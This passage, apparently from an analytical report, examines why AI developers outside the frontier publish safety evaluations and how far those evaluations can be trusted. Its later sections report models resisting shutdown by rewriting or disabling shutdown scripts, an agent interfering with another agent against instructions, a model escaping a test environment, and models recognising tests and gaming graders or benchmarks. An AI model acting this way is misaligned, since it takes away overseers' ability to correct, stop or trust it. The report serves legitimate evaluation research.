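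xAI also published more after its failing grade. The reviewers had criticised it for releasing no data on whether its models could do AI research, and the Grok 4.5 card included such tests. But that card is dated 14 July, a week after Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades. xAI must have planned the tests earlier.

Falling grades don't prove that scoring backfired. Anthropic and OpenAI also dropped slightly on information sharing, so the reviewers may have become stricter. One reviewer was new, the 2026 edition had two new indicators (neither about information sharing), and each expert could decide how to weigh the evidence. Grades also partly measure how much a company publishes, so a company that publishes more will tend to score better even if its models are no safer.

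A stronger test would compare graded companies with similar ones that the institute did not grade. MiniMax appeared in neither edition but still published its account of M4's dangerous abilities. With so few companies and several new laws, even that comparison could not isolate the effect of a grade.

### Whose reputation publication serves

A company and its home country don't always gain from the same disclosure. If DeepSeek publishes a careful evaluation, foreigners may think a little better of Chinese AI, which also benefits Alibaba and Tencent. If the results are alarming, DeepSeek suffers most, but the country may be embarrassed too. A government that cares about its image is therefore likely to favor joint pledges and general policies, and to be more nervous about bad results for a named model.

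The Chinese state's behaviour mostly fits this description. CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, organised the companies' commitments and promised to encourage disclosure, but it has usually left model names out of its own reports of bad results. The ministry's backing gives the commitments more weight than an ordinary voluntary pledge. Singer notes that recommendations and a pledge from the same industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signs may therefore be as concerned with its regulator as with foreign opinion.

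Some Chinese results have probably stayed private because officials are wary of reputations for risk, but the state doesn't suppress every alarming disclosure. The state-run Global Times carried MiniMax's account of M4 in an English-language article about how Chinese companies were strengthening security. The story may have been acceptable because it ended with MiniMax restricting the model. If a Chinese developer published an equally alarming result without a remedy, the state's response would better show what it allows.

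Companies also seek standing of their own. DeepSeek's paper in Nature, for example, brought scientific prestige to the company and its researchers.

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and its interests matched those of Naver, which signed the safety commitments there and published its framework a month later, well before the deadline. France hosted the next summit, in Paris, but its best-known developer, Mistral, missed the deadline set for that event. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies, although the EU was a leader in regulating AI safety. Either Mistral didn't believe that France's reputation depended on the company's safety framework, or it didn't consider that a good enough reason to write one.

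## Recruitment and concern about the risks

A developer's reputation also matters to the researchers it hopes to hire, who can't see inside the company before they join. An applicant can learn from a detailed model card which dangers the company tests for, how good the work is, and whether managers let staff report bad results. Someone who cares about AI safety might choose that company over one that pays the same or slightly more.

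Current staff already know how seriously their employer takes safety, so they learn little from a published safety report. The report does give them public credit for their work, which should help their careers. It also gives their team some protection, because outsiders who have seen one report will notice if the next one doesn't appear.

The benefit depends heavily on how many potential hires care about safety. Suppose a follower employs 1,000 researchers at an average of $500,000 a year, and those who care about safety will work for 5% less if it publishes. If one in ten cares, the company saves $2.5 million a year, which is less than the $4 million that publishing a demanding test cost a careful developer in the earlier example. If one in five cares, it saves $5 million, which covers the cost. A company might also publish to hire a single exceptional researcher whose work is worth more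 than $5 million.

### What draws researchers to a follower

The best-known resignation over safety was at OpenAI, a leading developer. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024. He complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic later that month. OpenAI had been publishing system cards for more than a year by then. His case shows that some researchers change employers over safety, and that publishing evaluations may not be enough to keep them if they think the company is neglecting safety work.

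Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast, described very different motives in a personal blog post in September 2026. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match his own skills within a year, but thought other companies would build such models even if he stopped working. He also wanted everyone to have open and cheap access to the most advanced AI, and didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. The company's open weights probably attract someone like Liu. DeepSeek's later promise to withhold some models on safety grounds might make it a little less attractive to him.

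MiniMax has tried to keep its staff by giving them shares. 每日经济新闻's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026) reports that the company's founder, Yan Junjie, promised in July to give long-term contributors 4% of the company from his own shares over four years. At that week's price, the stake was worth about $430 million, many times what a large programme of safety testing would cost.

Developers behind the frontier can also impress engineers by publishing work unrelated to safety. In July, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 along with a technical report and some of its own infrastructure software, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. An engineer can judge from that code whether Moonshot would be a good place to work.

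Recruitment is a plausible motive for publishing, but these cases give it little support, since none shows a researcher joining or staying with a follower because it published a safety evaluation. Surveys of people who turned down job offers would be better evidence, as would a fall in resignations after a company began publishing evaluations.

### Hiring at home

Recruitment is a more plausible motive for xAI and Meta than for most other developers behind the frontier, because these two compete with the leading developers for the same people. The researchers at rival companies who criticised the launch of Grok 4 are the kind of people xAI would want on a safety team.

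DeepSeek has hired largely from Chinese universities, and its main competitors for those graduates are other Chinese companies. Most of these companies publish little about safety, so applicants who care about it have few better options in China, and a company loses few recruits by not publishing. The first company to publish regularly might stand out. Zhipu comes closest to doing so, and put its safety scores in technical papers, where researchers would see them. But those papers were mainly about how the models worked, so Zhipu would have had good reason to write them anyway.

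The explanation would fit Chinese developers better if many Chinese researchers worried about the dangers, and there is some evidence that senior ones do. SemiAnalysis read 102 Chinese texts about AI and found that technical scientists raised frontier risks in 86% of theirs, while serving officials did so in 23%. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large, even if each group had written only 20 of the texts. How SemiAnalysis chose the texts could matter more than chance. Scientists often speak at conferences about AI risk, whereas officials tend to write about industry or public order, so the two groups may have been writing about different subjects.

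Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three prominent scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. It argues that thinkers like these help shape Chinese policy, and that officials in Beijing don't fully control Chinese companies. Zhou heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the framework DeepSeek cites for its red lines, so at least one worried scientist's institution has influenced a company's policy.

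China's leadership has addressed the subject, despite the low figure for officials. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for close attention to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Endogenous risks come from the technology itself, and derivative ones from how people use it. Officials often take up a leader's themes, so the gap might be smaller in texts written after that speech.

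Worry among scientists does not seem to be enough to make companies publish, since SemiAnalysis found results for only 3.6% of releases. The scientists who raise these risks mostly don't decide what a company publishes. The executives who do decide also have to consider officials and investors, who may not share the concern.

### What founders have said

A founder's statement that safety matters is weak evidence of concern, because a founder who didn't care would have much the same reasons to make it. A sacrifice is better evidence, but it shows only that the company wanted something more than what it gave up, and that could be a regulator's goodwill. The most convincing act would cost the company money and please nobody it depended on.

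Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, made the strongest recent statement on safety by the head of a Chinese developer. In a letter to staff and supporters on 11 July 2026, which 华尔街见闻's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) prints in full, he announced a two-year plan to prioritize advanced research over short-term sales. Tang wrote that, of the plan's four parts, he most wanted to stress safety. He wanted to build ethics and the law into the model's values from the start, without relying on safeguards added later. He also argued that research on superintelligence and research on controlling it had to advance together.

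Tang promised resources on the order of 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, for interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions internally. That is about 13 times the company's 2025 revenue. Spending that much would be an enormous sunk cost, but outsiders would struggle to check the promise as it stands, because the letter gives no yearly budget or first deadline, and "resources" could include computing power the company would have bought anyway.

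Tang also planned to let AI train itself, using a system that would rewrite its own code inside a secure environment and improve faster than human engineers could improve it. DeepSeek's policy lists self-improvement as one way people might lose control of a model. Tang may sincerely believe that Zhipu can do this safely, and he called for stronger safety measures as models become more capable. But he also wrote that anything short of reaching the top would be failure, which leaves little room for stopping if the safety research falls behind. ChinaTalk reports that in June he had told Elon Musk on X that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model before the end of the year.

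Tang had other reasons to write the letter when he did. 钛媒体's *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (2026) reads it as a message to investors. Some early shareholders had just become free to sell, and an ambitious long-term plan gave them a reason to keep their shares. Popa's *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (2026) connects the letter to policy in Beijing. Four days before the letter, Reuters had reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Tang's argument that real security comes from openness and shared oversight was also an argument against those limits, which would have hurt his company.

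The letter also praised GLM-5.2, which refused none of CAISI's attack-building tasks, and emphasised that anyone could download it and use it commercially. The following month, Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which is better evidence of concern about the risks than anything in the letter.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has not spoken publicly about the dangers. Yet DeepSeek was the first of the two companies to publish a detailed policy on when to withhold a model, although their founders' public statements would have suggested Zhipu. Liang's silence may reflect a private temperament, or caution in a country where a reputation for risk is damaging, so it is weak evidence of whether he is worried.

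Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He founded xAI the same year, and a pause would have done it little harm, because it had no model of its own and would have gained time to catch up. His support for California's SB 1047 in August 2024 is better evidence of concern, since the bill would also have applied to xAI. But the governor vetoed it, so xAI never had to comply.

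Eleven months after Musk backed the bill, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, so his warnings would have been a poor guide to how his company handled that launch.

### Moonshot weakens a model

Moonshot made a bigger sacrifice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company had removed hacking-related material from the model's training to make its open release less dangerous. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training.

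Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Leaving a skill out of training suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse, because people who download the model can train away refusals. If the model never learned the skill, they have to find the material and teach it themselves.

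Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test that it has not published. The test gives a model real, recently disclosed flaws and counts how many it can turn into working attacks within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores for two other models as well:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
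| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, open-weight | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3, and removing the data reduced that gain by a modest 9.5 points, about a sixth. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the unfiltered build would succeed 54% of the time on a single attempt and the released model 43%. Someone using the released model could then match the unfiltered build's success rate over three attempts by making four or five. Extra attempts would probably help less in practice, because the tasks that the released model fails are likely to be the hardest.

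The removal also left K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's open model, which the unfiltered build would have outscored. On this test, Moonshot avoided giving attackers a better free tool than they already had. Its stated aim was less strict. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models count towards that frontier, so a developer could follow the rule and still release the most dangerous open-weight model. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the limit also rises whenever the leading models improve.

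It's hard to tell how much Moonshot gave up. The company reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on a general test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the removal doesn't seem to have badly damaged its main product. But Moonshot lost some appeal to customers who want a model for security work, a use that Z.ai had made a selling point two months earlier. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders check old software, and a weaker model presumably helps them less.

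Outside pressures could have led a company unconcerned about the risks to make the same cut. A week before the announcement, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. One week is too short to retrain a model of this size, but Moonshot could have expected such rules since the reports in July. That month the White House also accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave it a reason to look responsible in Washington too.

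A wish to please governments is a weaker explanation for the published comparison. Moonshot could have announced only that it had removed dangerous data, and readers would probably have imagined a larger effect. By giving both scores, it showed that most of the ability remained. It also showed that its model was very capable, which some customers would like. Outsiders can test the released weights on their own tasks, but they can't check how much the filtering reduced the ability without the unfiltered build.

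Moonshot had been less careful with K3. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards. K3 was far behind the leading models at hacking, so the release would have met the aim the company stated in October. K3.1 Pro was much more capable, so Moonshot could reasonably have treated the two models differently even if its level of concern hadn't changed.

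### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba launched its flagship model Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed, although it had released the weights of earlier flagships. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company also kept training material about defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws, removed material meant to improve attack skills, and added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

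Closed weights give Alibaba more control over misuse, but they also protect its income. The company charges $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max. If it released the weights, any cloud company could run the same model and charge less. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee concluded that month that Chinese developers of open-weight models had entered a "monetization phase". A company in that position would want to close its best model regardless of its views on safety.

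Judging by Alibaba's own charts, revenue is more likely to have been its main reason for withholding Qwen4-Max. On a general test of coding agents, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Moonshot had promised to release the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, so a stronger open model for coding would soon be available to anyone. Coding scores don't measure hacking directly, and Qwen4-Max might be more dangerous than they suggest. Still, withholding it would have done little to keep dangerous abilities out of attackers' hands.

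Removing attack-related material from the training data is better evidence of concern. Alibaba could have protected its revenue without doing so, and a company that hosts its own model can also use filters to block dangerous requests. But Alibaba had reputational reasons to act. Three weeks before the launch, Cohere reported that another Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Alibaba had probably chosen Qwen4-Max's training data by then, but the report gave it a good reason to emphasise safety at the launch. Outsiders would need scores with and without the change, like those Moonshot provided, to judge how much it achieved.

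Tencent has limited some of its models too, but that alone isn't evidence of concern about the risks. A company may limit a model to save computing power, satisfy a regulator or reserve the best features for paying customers. A clear account of which abilities Tencent removed, and what it lost by removing them, would help distinguish these motives.

### The Moonshot test incident

Concern about safety should also make a company more willing to report its own failures. In August 2026 news emerged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for testing hacking skills. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) attributes the account to Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company. Because Frontier Security disclosed the escape, the episode is not evidence that Moonshot reports its own failures.

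The weights of K3 were public by then, so Moonshot may have learned of the escape from the same disclosure as everyone else, and it would be unfair to conclude that Moonshot had hidden it. The Straits Times also notes similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the escape isn't evidence that Moonshot was unusually careless. Like Enkrypt AI, Frontier Security benefits from attention to such failures.

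The changes to K3.1 Pro came 11 weeks after the news. Removing hacking-related data makes a model less able to break out of a test, but doesn't directly change whether it will try. According to Constantin, K3 had been looking for a benchmark's answers online, which is as much a problem of behaviour as of skill. Moonshot would have addressed the behaviour more directly by publishing how often K3.1 Pro tried to leave a test environment.

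The closest comparison is MiniMax's disclosure, which Ma reported, that M4 had found ways to attack the company's own systems. Outsiders might never have known if MiniMax had kept quiet, so the disclosure is good evidence of candour. Moonshot's silence is weaker evidence of secrecy, because outsiders don't know whether it saw K3 try to escape in its own tests before it released the weights. If it did, its silence would count heavily against it.

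## How much a published evaluation shows

A published evaluation can be useful whatever the developer's motive for publishing it. Most of its value depends on five questions:

- Who chose the tests?
- Who ran them?
- Could the developer change or block the results?
- Did the testers use the version that the public can get?
- Did the results decide anything?

The choice of tests matters even when everyone runs them honestly. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 put the model level with leading American ones on a range of benchmarks. CAISI, which chose its own tests before it had any results, found that V4 did worse on some that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including one in software engineering and one in hacking. A developer wants a high score on tests of ability like these, but it may prefer a low one when the ability is dangerous. It can get a low score by choosing tasks that are too hard for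 any current model. Outsiders can't check for this if the tasks are unpublished, as in Moonshot's hacking test.

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to judge a model generously, but they usually know less about how to get the best performance out of it. If they conclude that it can't do something dangerous, they may not have tried hard enough.

A developer that can block bad results can also keep trying until it gets a good one. Suppose a model is unsafe enough that only three in ten evaluators would give it a clean report. If the developer quietly hires four and publishes only the best report, there is a 76% chance that the published report is clean.

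### An assessment DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) does well on most of these questions. DeepSeek commissioned it for a fee that was agreed in advance and didn't depend on the results. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings. A developer that expected a very bad report would be less willing to accept those terms, so accepting them is some evidence of confidence.

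DeepSeek still decided which model Concordia would assess, and when. It chose the version released on 13 August 2026, which was much safer than the April version, and DeepSeek probably knew that before it signed. Concordia also sells consulting, so it may want more work from DeepSeek. It also co-wrote the framework that DeepSeek's policy cites for its red lines. None of this shows that Concordia softened its conclusions, and some of them are unflattering.

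Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested five areas:

| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model helps users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a whole attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | It beats human scores on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
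| Chemistry | It knows a lot, but less than the best models in the comparison |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's. It avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long. It sometimes resists shutdown |

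The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. Under the policy DeepSeek published a week later, these results would probably have put the model in the lowest tier in every area, so it would not have needed the ethics committee's approval.

The tiers depend on what a model can do, but Concordia was also worried about how well its protections hold. When testers attacked the safeguards and adapted their attempts as they went, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's guardrails improved the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology, but people who download the weights don't get those guardrails. According to Stan, the American research group FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

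The result that made headlines came from a test of whether the model would let itself be switched off. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that Concordia gave the model a task in a work environment containing a script that would shut it down afterwards. The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

Faisal points out that Concordia's public summary doesn't give the number of cases. With 50 cases in each condition, the margin of error would put the rate between about 28% and 54% without guardrails and between 6% and 24% with them, so the guardrails would clearly have helped even though neither rate would be precise. Concordia built the situation to provoke the behaviour, so neither rate is the chance that the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.

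Concordia tested DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails, so it came closer than most evaluators to covering both the hosted service and the downloaded model. But it worked entirely through an API, so it couldn't examine what happens when someone trains the downloaded weights further. It also published its assessment 104 days after DeepSeek released the model, too late to affect that release.

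### A test DeepSeek didn't pay for

A month earlier, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, had published tests of a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through the API open to any customer.

In 39% of tests, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down after being warned that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, and that a developer could prevent much of the problem with a clear instruction. But in a separate long task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory even though Fangcun had told it not to interfere.

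The near match between Fangcun's 39% and Concordia's 40% is probably a coincidence, because the models, set-ups and ways of counting were different. More broadly, both evaluators found that DeepSeek's newer models are safer than its earlier ones but still sometimes resist shutdown. DeepSeek paid Concordia and not Fangcun, yet Concordia's findings on this were no more favourable, which is mildly reassuring about Concordia.

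Fangcun isn't entirely disinterested either. Stan reports that Fangcun worked with Tencent in November to test the Hy4 model before release, so it already partners with developers and might like to work with DeepSeek too. An unpaid report on a famous model is a good way to attract such work.

Applying the five questions to four evaluations of followers' models gives an awkward result:

| Evaluation | Who chose and ran the tests | Could the developer block it? | What the testers used | Effect on the release |
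|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Concordia | No, by agreement | The API, with and without guardrails | None, 104 days too late |
| Fangcun AI on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Fangcun | No | The public API | None, published after release |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | CAISI | No | The downloaded weights | None, published after release |
| xAI on Grok 4 | xAI, with unnamed outsiders for hacking | Yes | The versions in use about six weeks after launch | xAI added filters for biology and chemistry |

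Only xAI's evaluation is known to have changed the model's safeguards, and it was also the one the developer controlled most. Outsiders can be trusted to report bad news, but they often get the model too late for their findings to change anything. Testing like Tencent's, where outside firms see the model before release, could combine both advantages, provided that the developer can't suppress the report.

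### Models that recognise a test

Both Concordia and Fangcun warned that the DeepSeek models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it can distort results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may behave well because it infers that someone is checking, or badly because it infers that its actions have no real consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately do poorly, or cheat by using information about how tests work.

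Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model short questions about where each record came from. Given one record of each kind, a model that was guessing would rate the evaluation record as more test-like 50% of the time. The weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. These results show what models can recognise when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they act on it.

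Several groups have looked for unprompted signs that Chinese models recognise when they are being tested. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, used a test originally from Anthropic that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80%. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives the score for Kimi K2.6. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC gives the scores for the other two models Neo Research tested, in a news page summary of the South China Morning Post's report.

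| Tester | Model | Share showing awareness | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo Research | Kimi K2.6 | 60% | Threats to the model's goals or operation |
| Neo Research | GLM-5.1 | 39% | The same |
| Neo Research | DeepSeek V4 Pro, earlier version | 17% | The same |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 80% | Shutdown, without guardrails |
| LatchBio | Kimi K3 | about 61% | Biology tasks |

The Concordia figure comes from Faisal. A shutdown test may be easier to recognise than Neo Research's scenarios, so the figure doesn't show that DeepSeek's models went from 17% to 80% over the summer.

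LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* counted how often a model mentioned a grader or a reference answer, or reasoned about how someone had written the task. K3's rate was 28%, more than twice Claude Sonnet 5's, and it sometimes did this when there was no grader. A model that imagines graders where there are none may not be good at recognising tests. But if it spends its effort working out how to satisfy a grader, its score may overstate how useful it would be to a scientist or an attacker.

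Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not better behaviour. A less capable model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested, so its results are easier to believe. This gives developers behind the frontier a small advantage, which will shrink as their models improve.

Concordia's numbers show how much awareness can matter. The rate that testers measure is an average of two rates:

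measured rate = (share aware × rate when aware) + (share unaware × rate when unaware)

Suppose that the model was aware it was being tested in 80% of the shutdown runs and resisted in 40% of all runs. Those published figures would fit any rate of resistance when unaware, from 0% if it resisted in half of the aware runs to 100% if it resisted in a quarter of them. If the model had been aware in only 20% of runs, the same 40% would narrow that range to between 25% and 50%.

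Evaluators could partly solve this problem by publishing separate rates for aware and unaware runs. The split would still be rough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Concordia checked its logs for signs of awareness and told readers to be careful with the shutdown result, which is more than many developers do. It also noticed that the model tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the task, though it found few cases where this gave an exact shortcut.

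Sometimes a model shows too much awareness of being tested for the results to be worth reporting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was in a test. Apollo Research had a similar difficulty with Meta's Muse Spark.

### A limit of one lie in two

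A result is more likely to affect a release if the developer has stated in advance what score would stop it. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 50%. This was the framework's only numerical limit for loss of control.

MASK compares two answers from the same model. Testers first ask a question neutrally to find out what the model says is true. Then they ask again in a situation that pushes it towards a different answer. In one example, the model is a marketing assistant told to make a zoo sound unmissable, and a visitor asks whether the zoo has living mammoths. The testers count a lie if the model contradicts its neutral answer.

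Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers to questions on which the model has no settled belief. Grok 2 lied on 63% of questions and was honest on 14%, and the rest counted as neither. A model could therefore stay within xAI's limit while answering honestly far less than half the time.

Critics' more basic complaint was that MASK provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. The pressure to lie comes from the model's instructions, so a high rate of lying mostly shows that the model puts obedience ahead of the truth. People who worry about losing control of AI usually worry about the opposite, a model that pursues aims nobody gave it. Such a model might well answer honestly in a test to gain people's trust, and would then score well on MASK. The zoo example is also easy to recognise as invented.

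xAI had partly anticipated this. It described loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and hard to specify, and presented deception as one tendency that might make them worse. It acknowledged that a model might change its behaviour if it recognised a test, and said it planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks. That is a reasonable defence of measuring honesty, since a model that readily deceives people is harder to supervise. It doesn't explain why lying on 49% of questions would be acceptable.

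Grok 4 had scored 43%. xAI published Grok 4's model card and the framework on the same day, so when it set the limit, it presumably knew that Grok 4 would pass.

The limit was nearly worthless as a safety measure, because xAI soon released a model that exceeded it. The model card for Grok Code Fast 1 gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Both points may be true, but the framework made no exception for weaker or more specialised models.

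xAI dropped the limit from its public framework in June 2026. The newer scoring in its Grok 4.5 card, which ignores obvious role-play, partly answers the complaint about invented situations. A limit of 50% would hardly constrain that model anyway, since its reported rate was below 1%.

### Grading the frameworks

xAI's rule was unusually specific. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 developers and found that most promises were much vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria drawn from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover four subjects with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the people who make the decisions.

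Each framework got a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, with 0 for no mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete account, and 100% for the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored three of the subjects and another scored governance. Two more checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind got 20%. The other nine were followers:

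| Developer | Overall | Best subject | Worst subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | Governance, 38% | Identifying risks, 17% |
| Meta | 21% | Analysing risks, 27% | Governance, 15% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Reducing risks, 28% | Identifying risks, 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | Reducing risks, 23% | Identifying risks, 11% |
| xAI | 16% | Identifying risks, 22% | Reducing risks, 5% |
| Nvidia | 16% | Governance, 23% | Analysing risks, 11% |
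| Magic | 11% | Analysing risks, 14% | Reducing risks, 8% |
| Naver | 10% | Governance, 18% | Identifying and analysing risks, 7% each |
| Cohere | 8% | Reducing risks, 12% | Analysing risks, 5% |

The median follower scored 16%, about half as much as Anthropic or OpenAI. G42 and Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind, so a developer can trail the leaders in ability and still write a better policy than one of them. However, Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. G42 may have scored well because the advice was good, or because the graders liked a document written to their own standards.

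The scores are low partly because the developers are being compared with nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its practices. But a company could score much higher, 54%, by copying the best part of every competitor's framework. This should especially appeal to followers, since they have already copied much else from the leaders.

Stelling and colleagues graded each framework on what the developer promised, not on whether the promises were sensible or kept, so the grades don't measure safety. Their rankings also depend on excluding everything else a developer publishes. AI Lab Watch, which counts more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

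Stelling and colleagues also found promises that had weakened over time. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's hacking scores later exceeded them. xAI published its final framework with those scores and left the limits out. xAI had called the earlier document a draft, so it hadn't broken a promise in force, but removing a limit after a model exceeds it makes the limit ineffective.

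The grading didn't include developers without a framework, among them Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax and, at the time, DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 would probably gain marks for its committee and its separate rule for open weights. It would likely lose some for its tiers, because Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure risk against their competitors can weaken standards together.

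### Promises without checks in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry offers a precedent for frameworks that no outside body enforces. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and dealing openly with local communities. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections, and the association didn't expel members for failing to comply.

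King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined how the programme worked between 1987 and 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies. They weighted the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government by how harmful each chemical was, then compared each plant with what they would expect for its size and industry, so that they could tell whether it was dirty for its kind or just large.

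King and Lenox (2000) found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar non-member plants.

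Neither study was an experiment, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, these results make it hard to argue that joining showed a company was clean. Dirty companies had the most to gain from a respectable label and could get it without changing much, so the label didn't separate them from clean ones.

The Seoul commitments have the same weakness, since they carry no formal penalty. Researchers could tell that Responsible Care members were falling behind because the law required every large plant, member or not, to report its emissions. AI is worse off in this respect, because nobody has comparable figures on the dangers of every developer's models.

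### Changing who pays the auditor

Outside checks help only if the checker can report honestly without being penalized for it. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

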